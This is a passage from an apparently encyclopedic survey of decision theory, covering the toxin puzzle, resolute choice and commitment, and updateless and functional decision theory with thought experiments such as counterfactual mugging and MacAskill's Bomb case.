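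The toxin puzzle has the same structure, except that your preferences never change. The sophisticated chooser foresees refusing the toxin, so cannot form the intention and gets nothing. The resolute chooser forms it, drinks the toxin and ends up $990,000 ahead. Levy points out that if Kavka is right, nobody can be naive here, because you would have to form an intention about tomorrow while ignoring what you expect to want tomorrow. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticizes both McClennen's and Gauthier's ways of connecting a rational intention to a rational act, and also examines Kavka's conclusions.

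Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) trace the disagreement to two assumptions. The "linking principle" is, roughly, that you can't rationally form an intention if you expect that it will be rational to abandon it. The "standard view" is that what you should do at any moment depends on how you rank your options at that moment. Sophisticated choosers accept both, so they must expect to give in to temptation. Resolute choosers keep the linking principle but go by the ranking they had when they made the resolution. According to the notes, this seems to leave too little room for agency at the time of action, as if the person were a machine locked into a plan. In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts reports the philosopher Michael Bratman's related complaint that resolute choosers can't change course when their evaluation of the options changes.

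Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, sought an account on which Ulysses should stick to his plan to walk past the bar, but no one is required to drink the toxin. You meet his "no-regret condition" if, when the plan is over, you would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having abandoned it. Ulysses meets it because tomorrow he will be glad he slept well, whereas after a night at the bar he would wish he had gone home. Someone who drinks the toxin does not meet it, because they would have been ill for a day and gained nothing, and if they had refused they would have the same million and no regrets. Bratman therefore rejects the standard view in cases of temptation but is sympathetic to Kavka's argument about the toxin.

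This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but it isn't obvious why regret you might feel tomorrow should have authority over you today. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, tries to explain this through self-trust. On this view, the regret that matters comes from looking back and wondering how you could have trusted that intention. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), which also offers a counterexample to Bratman's account, attributes this judgement to a "twice-future" perspective, from which you look back at the relation between the self who intended and the self who acted. But self-trust doesn't enable you to win the million either, since Levy quotes Hinchman as holding that nobody can form the intention "without ignorance, manifest irrationality or external measures".

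### Whether a decision has weight of its own

Jon Elster, who wrote *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), thought that resolute choice against one's preferences was impossible. In Verbeek's account, Elster holds that you prefer one thing to another if and only if you choose it when offered both. So if Ulysses prefers the bar when he gets there, he will go in. His only remedy is to do something now that causes him to have fewer options later, and that is easier than resisting would be. Taking the long way home to avoid the bar qualifies, but merely deciding to go home does not, because he could still go in.

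Verbeek objects that Elster gives no weight to Ulysses's decision to go home, even though that decision seems to justify him in waving to his friends and walking on. If preferences are judgements about which option is better, as Verbeek thinks, people can act against them. Verbeek also rejects Scott Shapiro's suggestion that a genuine decision makes the other option unavailable. If it did, deciding would always prevent weakness of will, and we could never criticize Ulysses for deciding to go home and then going to the bar.

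Verbeek's own account builds on Bratman's work on planning. People have limited time, information and reasoning ability, so they settle some questions in advance, and this helps only if the questions stay settled until something new comes up. Ulysses has a particular reason to decide at the office, because he trusts his judgement there more than his judgement outside the bar. He expected his preferences to change, so the change gives him no reason to reconsider. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "yucky" and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark has no reason to distrust his older self's judgement, so he should not resolve to avoid girls for good.

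Critics call this "bootstrapping", meaning that people could create reasons just by deciding. John Broome tries to avoid the problem by saying that a decision creates no reason to act, only a requirement either to carry it out or to reconsider it. Verbeek answers with a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane if it lands tails. When it lands tails, fairness requires giving the treat to Jane because of the mother's decision, since she could just as well have assigned the sides the other way round. The example is convincing, but the mother was choosing between two equally good plans, so it doesn't show that a decision can outweigh a day of pain.

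Ferrero (2010) argues in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* that decisions have a more limited authority. An earlier decision saves you the work of deliberating again by giving you a reason to set other considerations aside and do as you decided. It has this authority only while you are justified in believing that you would reach the same conclusion if you deliberated again. Precommitment devices instead add incentives unrelated to the original merits of the choice. Ferrero thinks that some theories, including McClennen's, make ordinary decisions look too much like these devices.

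Neither Verbeek's nor Ferrero's reason for planning justifies drinking the toxin. You already agree tonight with tomorrow's judgement that drinking is pointless, so you can't distrust it, and you know that deliberating again would lead you to leave the vial alone. An intention can have authority as advice from an earlier self who was better placed to judge, and that is enough to justify Ulysses in keeping to his plan. But you need Gauthier's or McClennen's stronger claim to justify carrying out a plan whose only benefit came from having it.

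### Intentions that refer to themselves

Gilbert Harman, in *Practical Reasoning* (1976), and John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), argued that intentions refer to themselves. If you intend to drink the toxin, you intend that this very intention will cause you to drink it. Suppose you form the intention tonight, forget it by morning, and then drink the toxin because you mistake it for water. You have done what you intended, but you have not carried out your intention, because it did not cause you to drink.

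This helps explain why being strapped to the couch is a doubtful way to win the money, since the toxin would run into your mouth whatever you intended. Gauthier says the billionaire would have to accept the straps as evidence that you intend to drink, rather than as a way to avoid having any intention about it.

On the self-referential view, you must expect at midnight that your intention will survive until tomorrow and move you to drink. Levy mentions an alternative to step 5, which is that nobody can intend to do what they know they will not do. This is close to Parfit's point about the hitchhiker. On that version, whether you can form the intention depends on what you know about yourself. If you always carry out your resolutions, you can expect to drink because you have resolved to, and this self-consistent expectation makes the resolution possible. If you always reconsider, you can be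 equally confident that you will refuse. That expectation is also self-consistent, but it prevents you from forming the intention.

But the theory describes only how the act must come about to fulfil the intention. It gives you no reason to let the intention have that effect. You could accept everything Harman and Searle say about intentions and still decide not to drink from the vial.

### Spohn's early decision

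In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should drink the toxin and take one box in Newcomb's problem. Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think it was self-pitying to complain that the world sometimes rewards irrationality.

His solution is to treat the decision as an event separate from the act, with effects of its own. He calls the resulting causal diagrams "reflexive", because in them agents take into account the decisions that cause their acts. The toxin puzzle then has two possible diagrams, depending on when you decide:

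- If you decide tomorrow, the decision causes only the drinking, which causes the illness. The scanner's reading, which determines the reward, has already happened.
- If you decide before midnight, the decision causes both the scanner's reading, and so the reward, and the drinking, and so the illness.

If you decide late, drinking can only make you worse off. If you decide early, deciding to drink brings both the reward and the illness, while deciding not to brings neither. The reward outweighs the illness, so a causal theorist decides to drink, even though the diagram contains no backward causation. Newcomb's problem works the same way if your decision to take one box influences both the prediction and your act.

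Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show that his account is not evidential decision theory. If smoking causes cancer, you should not smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, there is no point in abstaining. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some other route, a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks the decisions in Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle are like the desire in the third story, because they have side effects that matter. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Rationality*, he had already argued that a strategy should make later acts depend on the decision situations the person will face.

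Spohn and his critics disagree about whether anyone can decide early in the sense this requires. For Spohn, being decided includes intending to keep to the decision, refusing to reconsider it, and not even thinking that you might. On his account, you walk in at noon and drink the toxin "without wasting any further thought". Critics reply that this assumes the ability to precommit, which the toxin puzzle calls into question. Someone who decides tonight to do the dishes tomorrow still has to choose tomorrow whether to do them. If the same is true of the toxin, the choice at noon causes the drinking, and the diagram with the late decision is correct.

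Defenders answer that such an ability is easy to build. A computer program can store a decision and, when the situation arises, look up the stored answer before calculating a new one. They add that people also often do things because they decided to earlier, whatever they feel at the time. These examples show that an agent who decides early is possible, but not that someone who can reopen the question at noon is that kind of agent, or that it would be bad reasoning to reopen it. Spohn's diagrams show what a causal theorist should decide if a decision made before midnight will stick, but they don't explain what would make it stick.

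Newcomb's problem requires a further assumption, because people may first hear about the boxes after the prediction. Spohn suggests that they may discover, on reflection, that just being rational had committed them to taking one box all along. Similarly, someone can believe for years that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that his account of the toxin puzzle doesn't share the weakness.

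### What an agent must be like for its intentions to bind

To win the million by intention alone, you have to be someone who will treat the plan as final at noon, and you have to know this about yourself at midnight. Being likely to choose to drink after weighing the options again isn't enough. Gauthier argues that if you mean to keep refusal as an option, you already intend to refuse if that turns out to be best, which prevents a sincere commitment. Refusal has to be ruled out before you start to deliberate.

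However, the agent can keep the ability to change its mind. Gauthier allows people to reconsider when circumstances differ from what they expected, and an agent who would still drink after learning that the vial held a deadly poison would be no better at winning the money than one who would refuse. The agent has to ignore what it already considered when it made the plan, such as the pain and the money already being in the bank by then, but still respond to new considerations.

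Kavka's people who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves can also win, because they would lose something they value by breaking it. Step 2 of the argument is therefore false of them, and even an act-by-act chooser with the same pride would drink. The harder case is a person who cares only about the money and the pain, and who drinks because the plan as a whole was worth adopting. Gauthier thinks it would be mad not to be that sort of person. Levy can agree that being that sort of person would be advantageous and still think that drinking is irrational. Whoever is right, someone who has always chosen act by act can't become that sort of person between hearing the offer and midnight simply by seeing the advantage, and the contract doesn't allow them to hire a hypnotist to change them.

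## The policy of doing whatever one would have committed to

One way around the billionaire's deadline would be to commit, before any offer arrives, to a rule general enough to cover offers nobody has imagined yet. Elias Schmied proposed such a rule in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, posted on 8 July 2026. Schmied invited readers to always do, from then on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this the "great commitment".

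The rule is appealing because it requires no foresight. Ulysses could arrange to be tied up only because he already knew about the Sirens, and Schelling's house buyer had to find someone to bet with. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that one-off precommitments like these take planning and can use up resources. Schmied's first example is blackmail. Omega, a near-perfect predictor, threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs Omega a little, so it threatens only people it predicts will pay. If you could bind yourself beforehand to refuse, you would, and then Omega would not threaten you. Someone who has made the great commitment gets the same protection without having thought about blackmail.

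Schmied says the great commitment is good by definition. But it picks out no action until someone specifies what makes a commitment good and when to judge it. The hitchhiker's best policy is to pay if it is judged in the desert, but to keep the money if it is judged at the cash machine, after the ride is over. If people judge commitments by what they know at the moment of acting, following the great commitment is the same as choosing act by act. If a commitment counts as good whenever the great commitment approves of it, the rule is circular and permits anything.

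### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham avoids the circle by fixing both the measure and the standpoint. His cohesive decision theory ranks whole policies by their "cohesive expected utility":

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

- CS is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a particular comprehensive strategy, or policy.
- wᵢ is a possible world, and the sum runs over all of them.
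- ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence, or degree of belief, in that world given the strategy. In the evidential version, this is an ordinary conditional probability. In the causal version, it is the probability that the world would result if the agent followed the strategy.
- iu(wᵢ) is the utility that the agent initially assigned to that world.

The agent finds the policy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to the present situation. The formula does not require the agent to have made a plan or to have much willpower. Meacham differs here from Gauthier and McClennen, who ask people to keep commitments they actually made.

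This agent still uses what it has learned, because, as Meacham points out, a policy takes current beliefs as an input. For example, a policy can include carrying an umbrella whenever the agent believes it will rain. Initial credences determine which policy is best, and current beliefs determine which of its instructions applies. Some people ask why they should choose what seems reasonable by their initial credences rather than by their present ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by present credences, anyone who asks this is assuming what is in dispute. He thinks the theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct answers.

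Meacham admits that some of cohesive decision theory's answers are not intuitive. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The formula scores each policy as if she will follow all of it, so going and not drinking scores higher than staying at home. Under cohesive decision theory, she should therefore go to the bar, even though she will probably drink there. Strotz's consistent planner would stay at home. Doing what you would have committed to is risky if you will carry out only part of the commitment.

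The meaning of "initial" is also open. Meacham finds the literal reading, the first beliefs a person ever had, arbitrary. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, and also mentions the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Any of these could produce bad policies if the priors are bad. A second version of the formula uses the agent's current utilities and averages over what the agent now thinks its initial credences might have been, so it depends only on the agent's present state of mind.

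### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced a simple but hard test of such theories on 19 March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts you would have paid after tails. Omega now tells you, truthfully, that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

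Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just loses $100. The hitchhiker who pays at the cash machine has at least had the ride, whereas the person who pays Omega gets nothing and never will. The whole benefit of the policy was in an outcome that did not happen.

Causal theorists refuse to pay because paying can't change how the coin landed. Evidential theorists also refuse, since they already know it landed tails and paying would be evidence only that they were $100 poorer. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference entry, points out that both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. A follower of cohesive decision theory pays, provided they initially considered heads and tails equally likely and their policy can influence Omega's prediction or is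 evidence about it.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai reached the same answer by considering what a computer program should do. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), the agent is an AI that knows its own source code, S. It receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the physical world as another program that runs S as a subroutine. If S returns Y when given X, every program that calls S with X will receive Y, and any subroutine logically equivalent to S will also return Y for that input.

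The AI may be unsure which program describes the world, so Dai gives it a list of candidates. For each possible Y, it estimates how those programs would run and calculates

Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

Here E₁ is a complete run of the first program, E₂ of the second, and so on. P_Y is the probability of that combination of runs if the output is Y, and U is the utility of that combination. The AI returns the Y with the highest total. It never updates the probabilities of the candidate programs on X, so people came to call this updateless decision theory (UDT).

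Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. The AI's answer to Omega's request affects the program in two places. It determines whether the AI pays if the coin goes against it, and it influences Omega's prediction if the coin goes the other way. An AI that pays ends with nothing or $10,100, for an average of $5,050. One that refuses keeps its $100, so paying is again worth $4,950 more. Even if Omega's predictions are unreliable, paying is better at these stakes as long as Omega is over one percentage point more likely to predict payment from an AI that would pay than from one that would refuse.

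Dai's next example shows that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI states the probability that the next ball will be red. Every sequence of past draws is a separate input. The AI's output for a sequence matters only in runs of the program where that sequence occurs, so its best answer is the share of red balls among those left. It says 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball, just as an AI that updated would. The two kinds of AI can differ only when an AI's output for one input also affects runs in which it doesn't receive that input, as happens through Omega's prediction.

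Dai's original algorithm chose an output for one input at a time, which can fail when outputs have to fit together. Suppose one copy of an AI sees the number 1 and another sees the number 2, and they win a prize only if they give different answers. An AI that considers only the number 1 has no reason to prefer either answer. Dai later fixed this, and *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a version in which the AI evaluates every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at its input, then returns the output that the best mapping assigns to that input. This version is very close to Meacham's procedure.

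Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, modifies causal decision theory instead. In the version of CDT they discuss, the agent has a graph of what causes what. It sets the point on the graph that represents its own act to each option in turn, and recalculates everything downstream. A follower of FDT does this with the output of its decision function rather than with its physical act:

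FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is the graph, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. The "do" operation sets the function's output to a and recalculates everything that depends on it. "Argmax" then selects the a with the highest expected value. The agent's behaviour depends on the function, and so does the prediction of anyone who has modelled the agent accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other.

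The formula refers to itself because the agent's model of the world has to contain a variable for the output of the calculation the agent is performing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless. The agent can have a variable for its output before it knows the value, and a 1938 theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate representation of itself.

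The agent uses an observation to identify which output it is choosing, not to rule out possibilities. Suppose an FDT agent faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and it sees the million. It considers what its function should return on seeing a full box. Returning "one box" has an expected value of $990,010, from a 0.99 chance of $1,000,000 and a 0.01 chance of the $1,000 it would take on seeing an empty box. Returning "both" has an expected value of only $11,000, because the predictor would probably have left the box empty. So the agent leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see the million.

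The three theories differ in what the agent chooses, what it takes to depend on that choice, and whose probabilities it uses.

| | Cohesive decision theory | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | A policy for every decision problem | The output for one input or, in the later version, a mapping from all inputs to outputs | The output of its decision function for one input |
| What depends on the choice | What the policy causes or, in the evidential version, is evidence for | What follows logically from the program's having that output | Anything that computes the same function, and its effects |
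| Probabilities used | Initial credences | Fixed weights on possible world programs | The distribution P, without conditioning on x |

In counterfactual mugging, an agent using FDT pays if it treats "tails" as the observation x, but refuses if its probability distribution P already includes the fact that the coin landed tails. This refusal can't happen in UDT, because nothing the agent learns changes the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, which would bring it closer to UDT.

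The theories also treat correlations differently. In another version of Spohn's smoker case, a lesion rather than a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Yudkowsky observed that a causal theorist would gladly make a binding commitment to take one box before Newcomb's predictor made her prediction, but would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, since it would not prevent cancer. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking without any commitment, because the predictor models the agent's decision and the lesion does not. Someone using the evidential version of cohesive decision theory might give up smoking if their initial credences treated a policy of smoking as evidence of the lesion.

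All three can agree that ordinary evidential theorists go wrong in "XOR blackmail". You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the house is sound and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. Once the letter arrives, evidential theorists pay, because paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound. But a policy of paying doesn't make termites any less likely, and it costs $1,000 whenever the house is sound, so anyone choosing a policy beforehand would choose to refuse.

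UDT and FDT both need a way to work out what would be true if a program returned an output that it does not in fact return, and this problem is unsolved. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the problem could make the theory untenable. In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If the function in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both" implies that the opaque box is empty, and also that the box contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Their reply shows that people can reason this way, but it doesn't provide rules for doing so. Meacham's theory avoids the problem because a credence about how one will behave is an ordinary credence.

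### The Bomb case

MacAskill (2019) raises the best-known objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, while Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

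An agent using FDT takes Left and burns to death. As a policy, taking Left does no harm unless the predictor makes a mistake, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, whereas taking Right almost always costs $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who considers burning to death less bad than losing about $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that taking Left violates the basic principle that you should take the best option when you know for certain what each will bring, which he calls "Guaranteed Payoffs". People who pay the counterfactual mugger violate it too, but they lose only $100.

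Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, argues that taking Left is optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. On this view, someone who objects after seeing the bomb is like a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. But the gambler has already lost the money, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still take the other box. A closer comparison is a gambler who can still walk away without paying, and whether that gambler should pay is the original question.

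MacAskill also argues that evaluating choices by one's prior gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tried both and preferred hummus. You should obviously choose hummus, even though your prior favoured avocado. Demski answers that the policy with the highest prior expected utility is to choose whichever you turn out to prefer. This answer works for the same reason that Dai's AI can learn about the balls in the urn.

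Another reply is that MacAskill does not specify what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. In that case the bomb shows that the predictor made a mistake, and even UDT lets you take Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person would then take Right, because a real person who takes Left will burn, while a simulation is about to end whatever it chooses. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, with nothing to mark which person is "me". The commenter who made this point thought it a real problem for applying UDT to humans, but not for designing AI systems, which don't need selfish values.

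Schwarz considers a less exotic case, in which someone can ruin you by revealing a secret but will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you know you will never face a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since it is too late to avoid the threat. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

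One defender of FDT responded that you might be a hypothetical version of yourself in the blackmailer's reasoning, in which case refusing prevents the threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's argument has some force if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of you, but none if the blackmailer only knows your reputation.

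Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse, although people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim relies on the lifetime comparison, and its result depends on the environment, since someone could set out to punish followers of FDT. Schwarz adds that an engineer could get much of the benefit by building an agent that follows causal decision theory but has enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in. This would change what the agent wants without changing its decision theory. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems hardly ever arise.

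Some of MacAskill's other objections apply to FDT but not to the general policy of doing what one would have committed to. One involves a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anything like your decision function, so FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes, even though her predictions are better than chance. Another is that it may be indeterminate whether two physical systems compute the same function. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer might be computing a different function from ours, or it might be computing the same one, with the sign meaning "positive". Demski accepts that FDT might recommend two boxes against some weak predictors, and thinks the difficulty of identifying functions is a problem for any computational account of the mind.

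Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a causal theory for choosing policies that likewise does not condition on certain observations. Barnett argues that this is a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances. That is a good reason to want to be such an agent, but MacAskill can agree, because his alternative, "Global CDT", applies causal decision theory separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. The right sort of person to be might then be someone who sometimes performs the wrong act. Parfit had said much the same about the man who takes the drug.

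### Schmied's theory of commitment

Schmied thinks the two sides are answering different questions. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study how people should bind themselves to choices that will be irrational when the time comes. A causal theorist could then make the great commitment without believing that it is rational to burn to death.

Schmied rewrites MacAskill's case as "Bomb*" to avoid the ambiguity about the simulation. In Bomb*, Omega predicts what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and the alternative is a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The narrator weeps and almost grabs the glitter bomb, but takes Left out of loyalty to their past self. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether anyone could do this, but thinks people bind themselves in small ways all the time, for example by telling themselves to get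 up early. That example is limited evidence that someone could take the bomb, because getting up early usually still seems worthwhile on reflection, and taking the bomb does not.

Schmied also explains why Global CDT isn't enough. A person can form good dispositions only for the kinds of situation they anticipate, whereas someone who has made the great commitment works out the right precommitment in each situation as it arises. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a deterministic process, so that heads was never possible. Once you know the result, Global CDT gives no weight to heads, even when evaluating your dispositions, so it gives you no reason to pay, but someone who has made the great commitment still pays.

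Wei Dai objected in the comments that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too easily. Dai hopes to find an account on which people should always do what is rational, and thinks it is too early to accept that they should make their future selves irrational. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that winning people over with a compromise could leave them with more confused concepts in the long run. Schmied agrees that the proposal ultimately fails as a theory, because nobody can avoid metaphysical questions such as whether alternative realities exist. He defends it mainly as a way to make the recommendations easier to accept.

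Other readers were wary of the commitment itself. One wrote that part of their mind was screaming that making it without thinking it through would be stupid. Another asked whether they had just committed themselves to demanding $9 whenever they had to split $10 with someone. These complaints are fair. The rule is "tautologically good", as Schmied calls it, only while its content is unspecified. Once it includes particular priors and a view about what depends on one's policy, committing to it is a bet that can turn out badly.

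### Predictions made before the agent could commit

Schmied says the great commitment has the same practical consequences as FDT. But a causal theorist will make an exception for predictions made before her commitment, as the self-rewriting system in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* does. She has no reason to remove the exception later, because taking one box against an old prediction would still cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing.

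What an evidential theorist will commit to depends on what she has learned. Her commitment will cover a prediction that has already been made if she doesn't yet know what is in the box, but she won't commit to paying Omega if she already knows the coin landed tails.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that some defenders of CDT, including Burgess and Joyce, accept the inconsistency created by the causal theorist's exception and consider it rational. Schmied thinks the exception hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them accurately enough to distinguish people who would make the great commitment from people who would adopt FDT. That may be true in practice, but the exception is a problem in Bomb*, where Omega is long dead. If Omega made its prediction before the narrator made the great commitment, a commitment made for causal reasons does not cover the case, and the narrator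 is free to take the glitter bomb.

Committing earlier doesn't always help. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. Even a causal theorist who could bind herself from her first moment would take both boxes and get only $1,000. The causal version of cohesive decision theory gives the same result, because the agent's policy can't affect a prediction made before she was born. The evidential version has her take one box, unless her initial credences already include what the boxes contain.

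FDT has no such limit, because it evaluates a choice by what would have happened if the decision function had a different output, and the function didn't come into existence at a particular time. Schwarz's "Procreation" case shows that this can also do harm. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. A causal theorist in his position knows that no commitment he made could have affected his father's decision, so he stays childless and has a better life.

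## Which earlier self gets to decide

If you want to do what you would have committed to earlier, you have many earlier selves to choose from. They differ in their beliefs, their values and the possibilities they had thought of, so they can disagree about what you should do now.

A difference in beliefs is enough to reverse the answer. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging for smaller stakes, using a box of coins. Half the coins land heads 80 per cent of the time, and the other half 20 per cent. Omega draws a coin, tells you which kind it is, and tosses it. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $300 with a probability equal to your chance of paying after tails, averaged over both kinds of coin. This time the coin favours tails, and it lands tails.

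| Policy | Expected value before you know the kind of coin | Expected value once you know it favours tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$100 | −$20 |
| Pay only if the coin favours heads | +$65 | +$30 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Both columns describe your position before the toss. You should always pay according to the beliefs in the first column, so you should now hand over $100, but you should refuse according to the beliefs you held a moment later. The earlier standpoint has no obvious authority, since you knew less then. But if knowing more gives a standpoint authority, the one after the toss is better still, and paying is a pure loss from that standpoint. Using Meacham's "ur-priors", the beliefs someone should have with no evidence, would settle which standpoint to use, but not what those beliefs ought to be.

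Sometimes the earlier self would want to leave the choice to the later one. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe a coin that might have any bias, with all biases equally likely. You watch some practice flips, and then Omega asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, or gives you $100 if it lands tails and Omega predicts you would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts what you would do after the flips you actually saw, the best policy from the start is to use them, and to pay unless they put the probability of heads above 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips you might have seen, the best policy ignores them. The disagreement about the coin from the box would likewise disappear if Omega predicted what you would do with the kind of coin it had drawn. Paying only when the coin favours heads would then be worth $110 beforehand, against $100 for always paying,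 and refusing would be best from both standpoints.

### When the prior is wrong

An earlier self will defer to later evidence only when its own beliefs imply that it should, and those beliefs may be bad. In 2024, Martín Soto used this point to make a general argument against expecting too much of updateless choice.

Soto starts from a version of counterfactual mugging in which a distant digit of pi replaces the coin. Knowing the digit could be useful in many ways. But if you let it guide your actions, you will refuse to pay when it goes against you, and so you lose the benefit of being someone who pays. If you knew which situations you would face, you could commit to using the digit on a quiz show and ignoring it with Omega, but usually you don't know.

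Soto argues that if you learn everything first and then decide which information to use, either that decision depends on what you have learned, in which case the information is already influencing you, or it depends on your prior alone. So your prior determines when anything can overrule it, and you can't use a rule that is independent of beliefs to judge whether it does this well.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent that stays bound by its prior despite later evidence. Suppose you begin by giving equal weight to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. With the original stakes, a policy of paying the counterfactual mugger is worth $4,950 on Earth. If the lizards offer more than that for a policy of refusing, refusing is better overall. You would still refuse even after decades on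 Earth without seeing a lizard, because an updateless agent never reduces the weight it first gave to Lizard World.

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, since they respond to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty is choosing beforehand which information should affect one's actions. Another participant argued that updateless agents should do at least as well as ordinary ones, since they can adopt an ordinary agent's policy whenever it is better. But they use their prior to judge when it is better. Dai's AI learned about the balls in the urn because its prior described the urn correctly, but neither Yudkowsky's argument nor the other participant's helps an agent whose prior is badly wrong.

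Even an accurate prior can lead to conduct that many people would find hard to accept. In another of Demski's cases, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week to someone willing to keep paying. An updateless agent that values each dollar equally pays forever, because the calculation never changes. Demski suspects that people who would gladly pay in the first week may feel foolish by the hundredth, when they have lost $10,000.

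Demski considers a requirement called "eventual learning". At any time, the agent acts on its prior updated with what it had learned by some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward without limit. Such an agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. Demski does not insist on this as a rule of rationality. An imaginary critic in the essay objects that UDT departs from ordinary behaviour only for a good reason, and that an agent forced to ignore such reasons would want to rewrite itself. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior need not be a good reason, since people are still learning which prior they ought to use and should be free to do so. This answer is convincing in the lizard case, but less so for the weekly payments, because nobody there doubts that the coin was fair.

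### When the earlier self was unsure what it wanted

Uncertainty about values can have the same effect. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes people who build a superintelligent AI before they know whether they value puppies or rainbows. They consider the two equally likely, and the AI will find out which within three seconds. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows.

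At first there is no problem. An updateless AI learns what its makers want and provides it, because that policy has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

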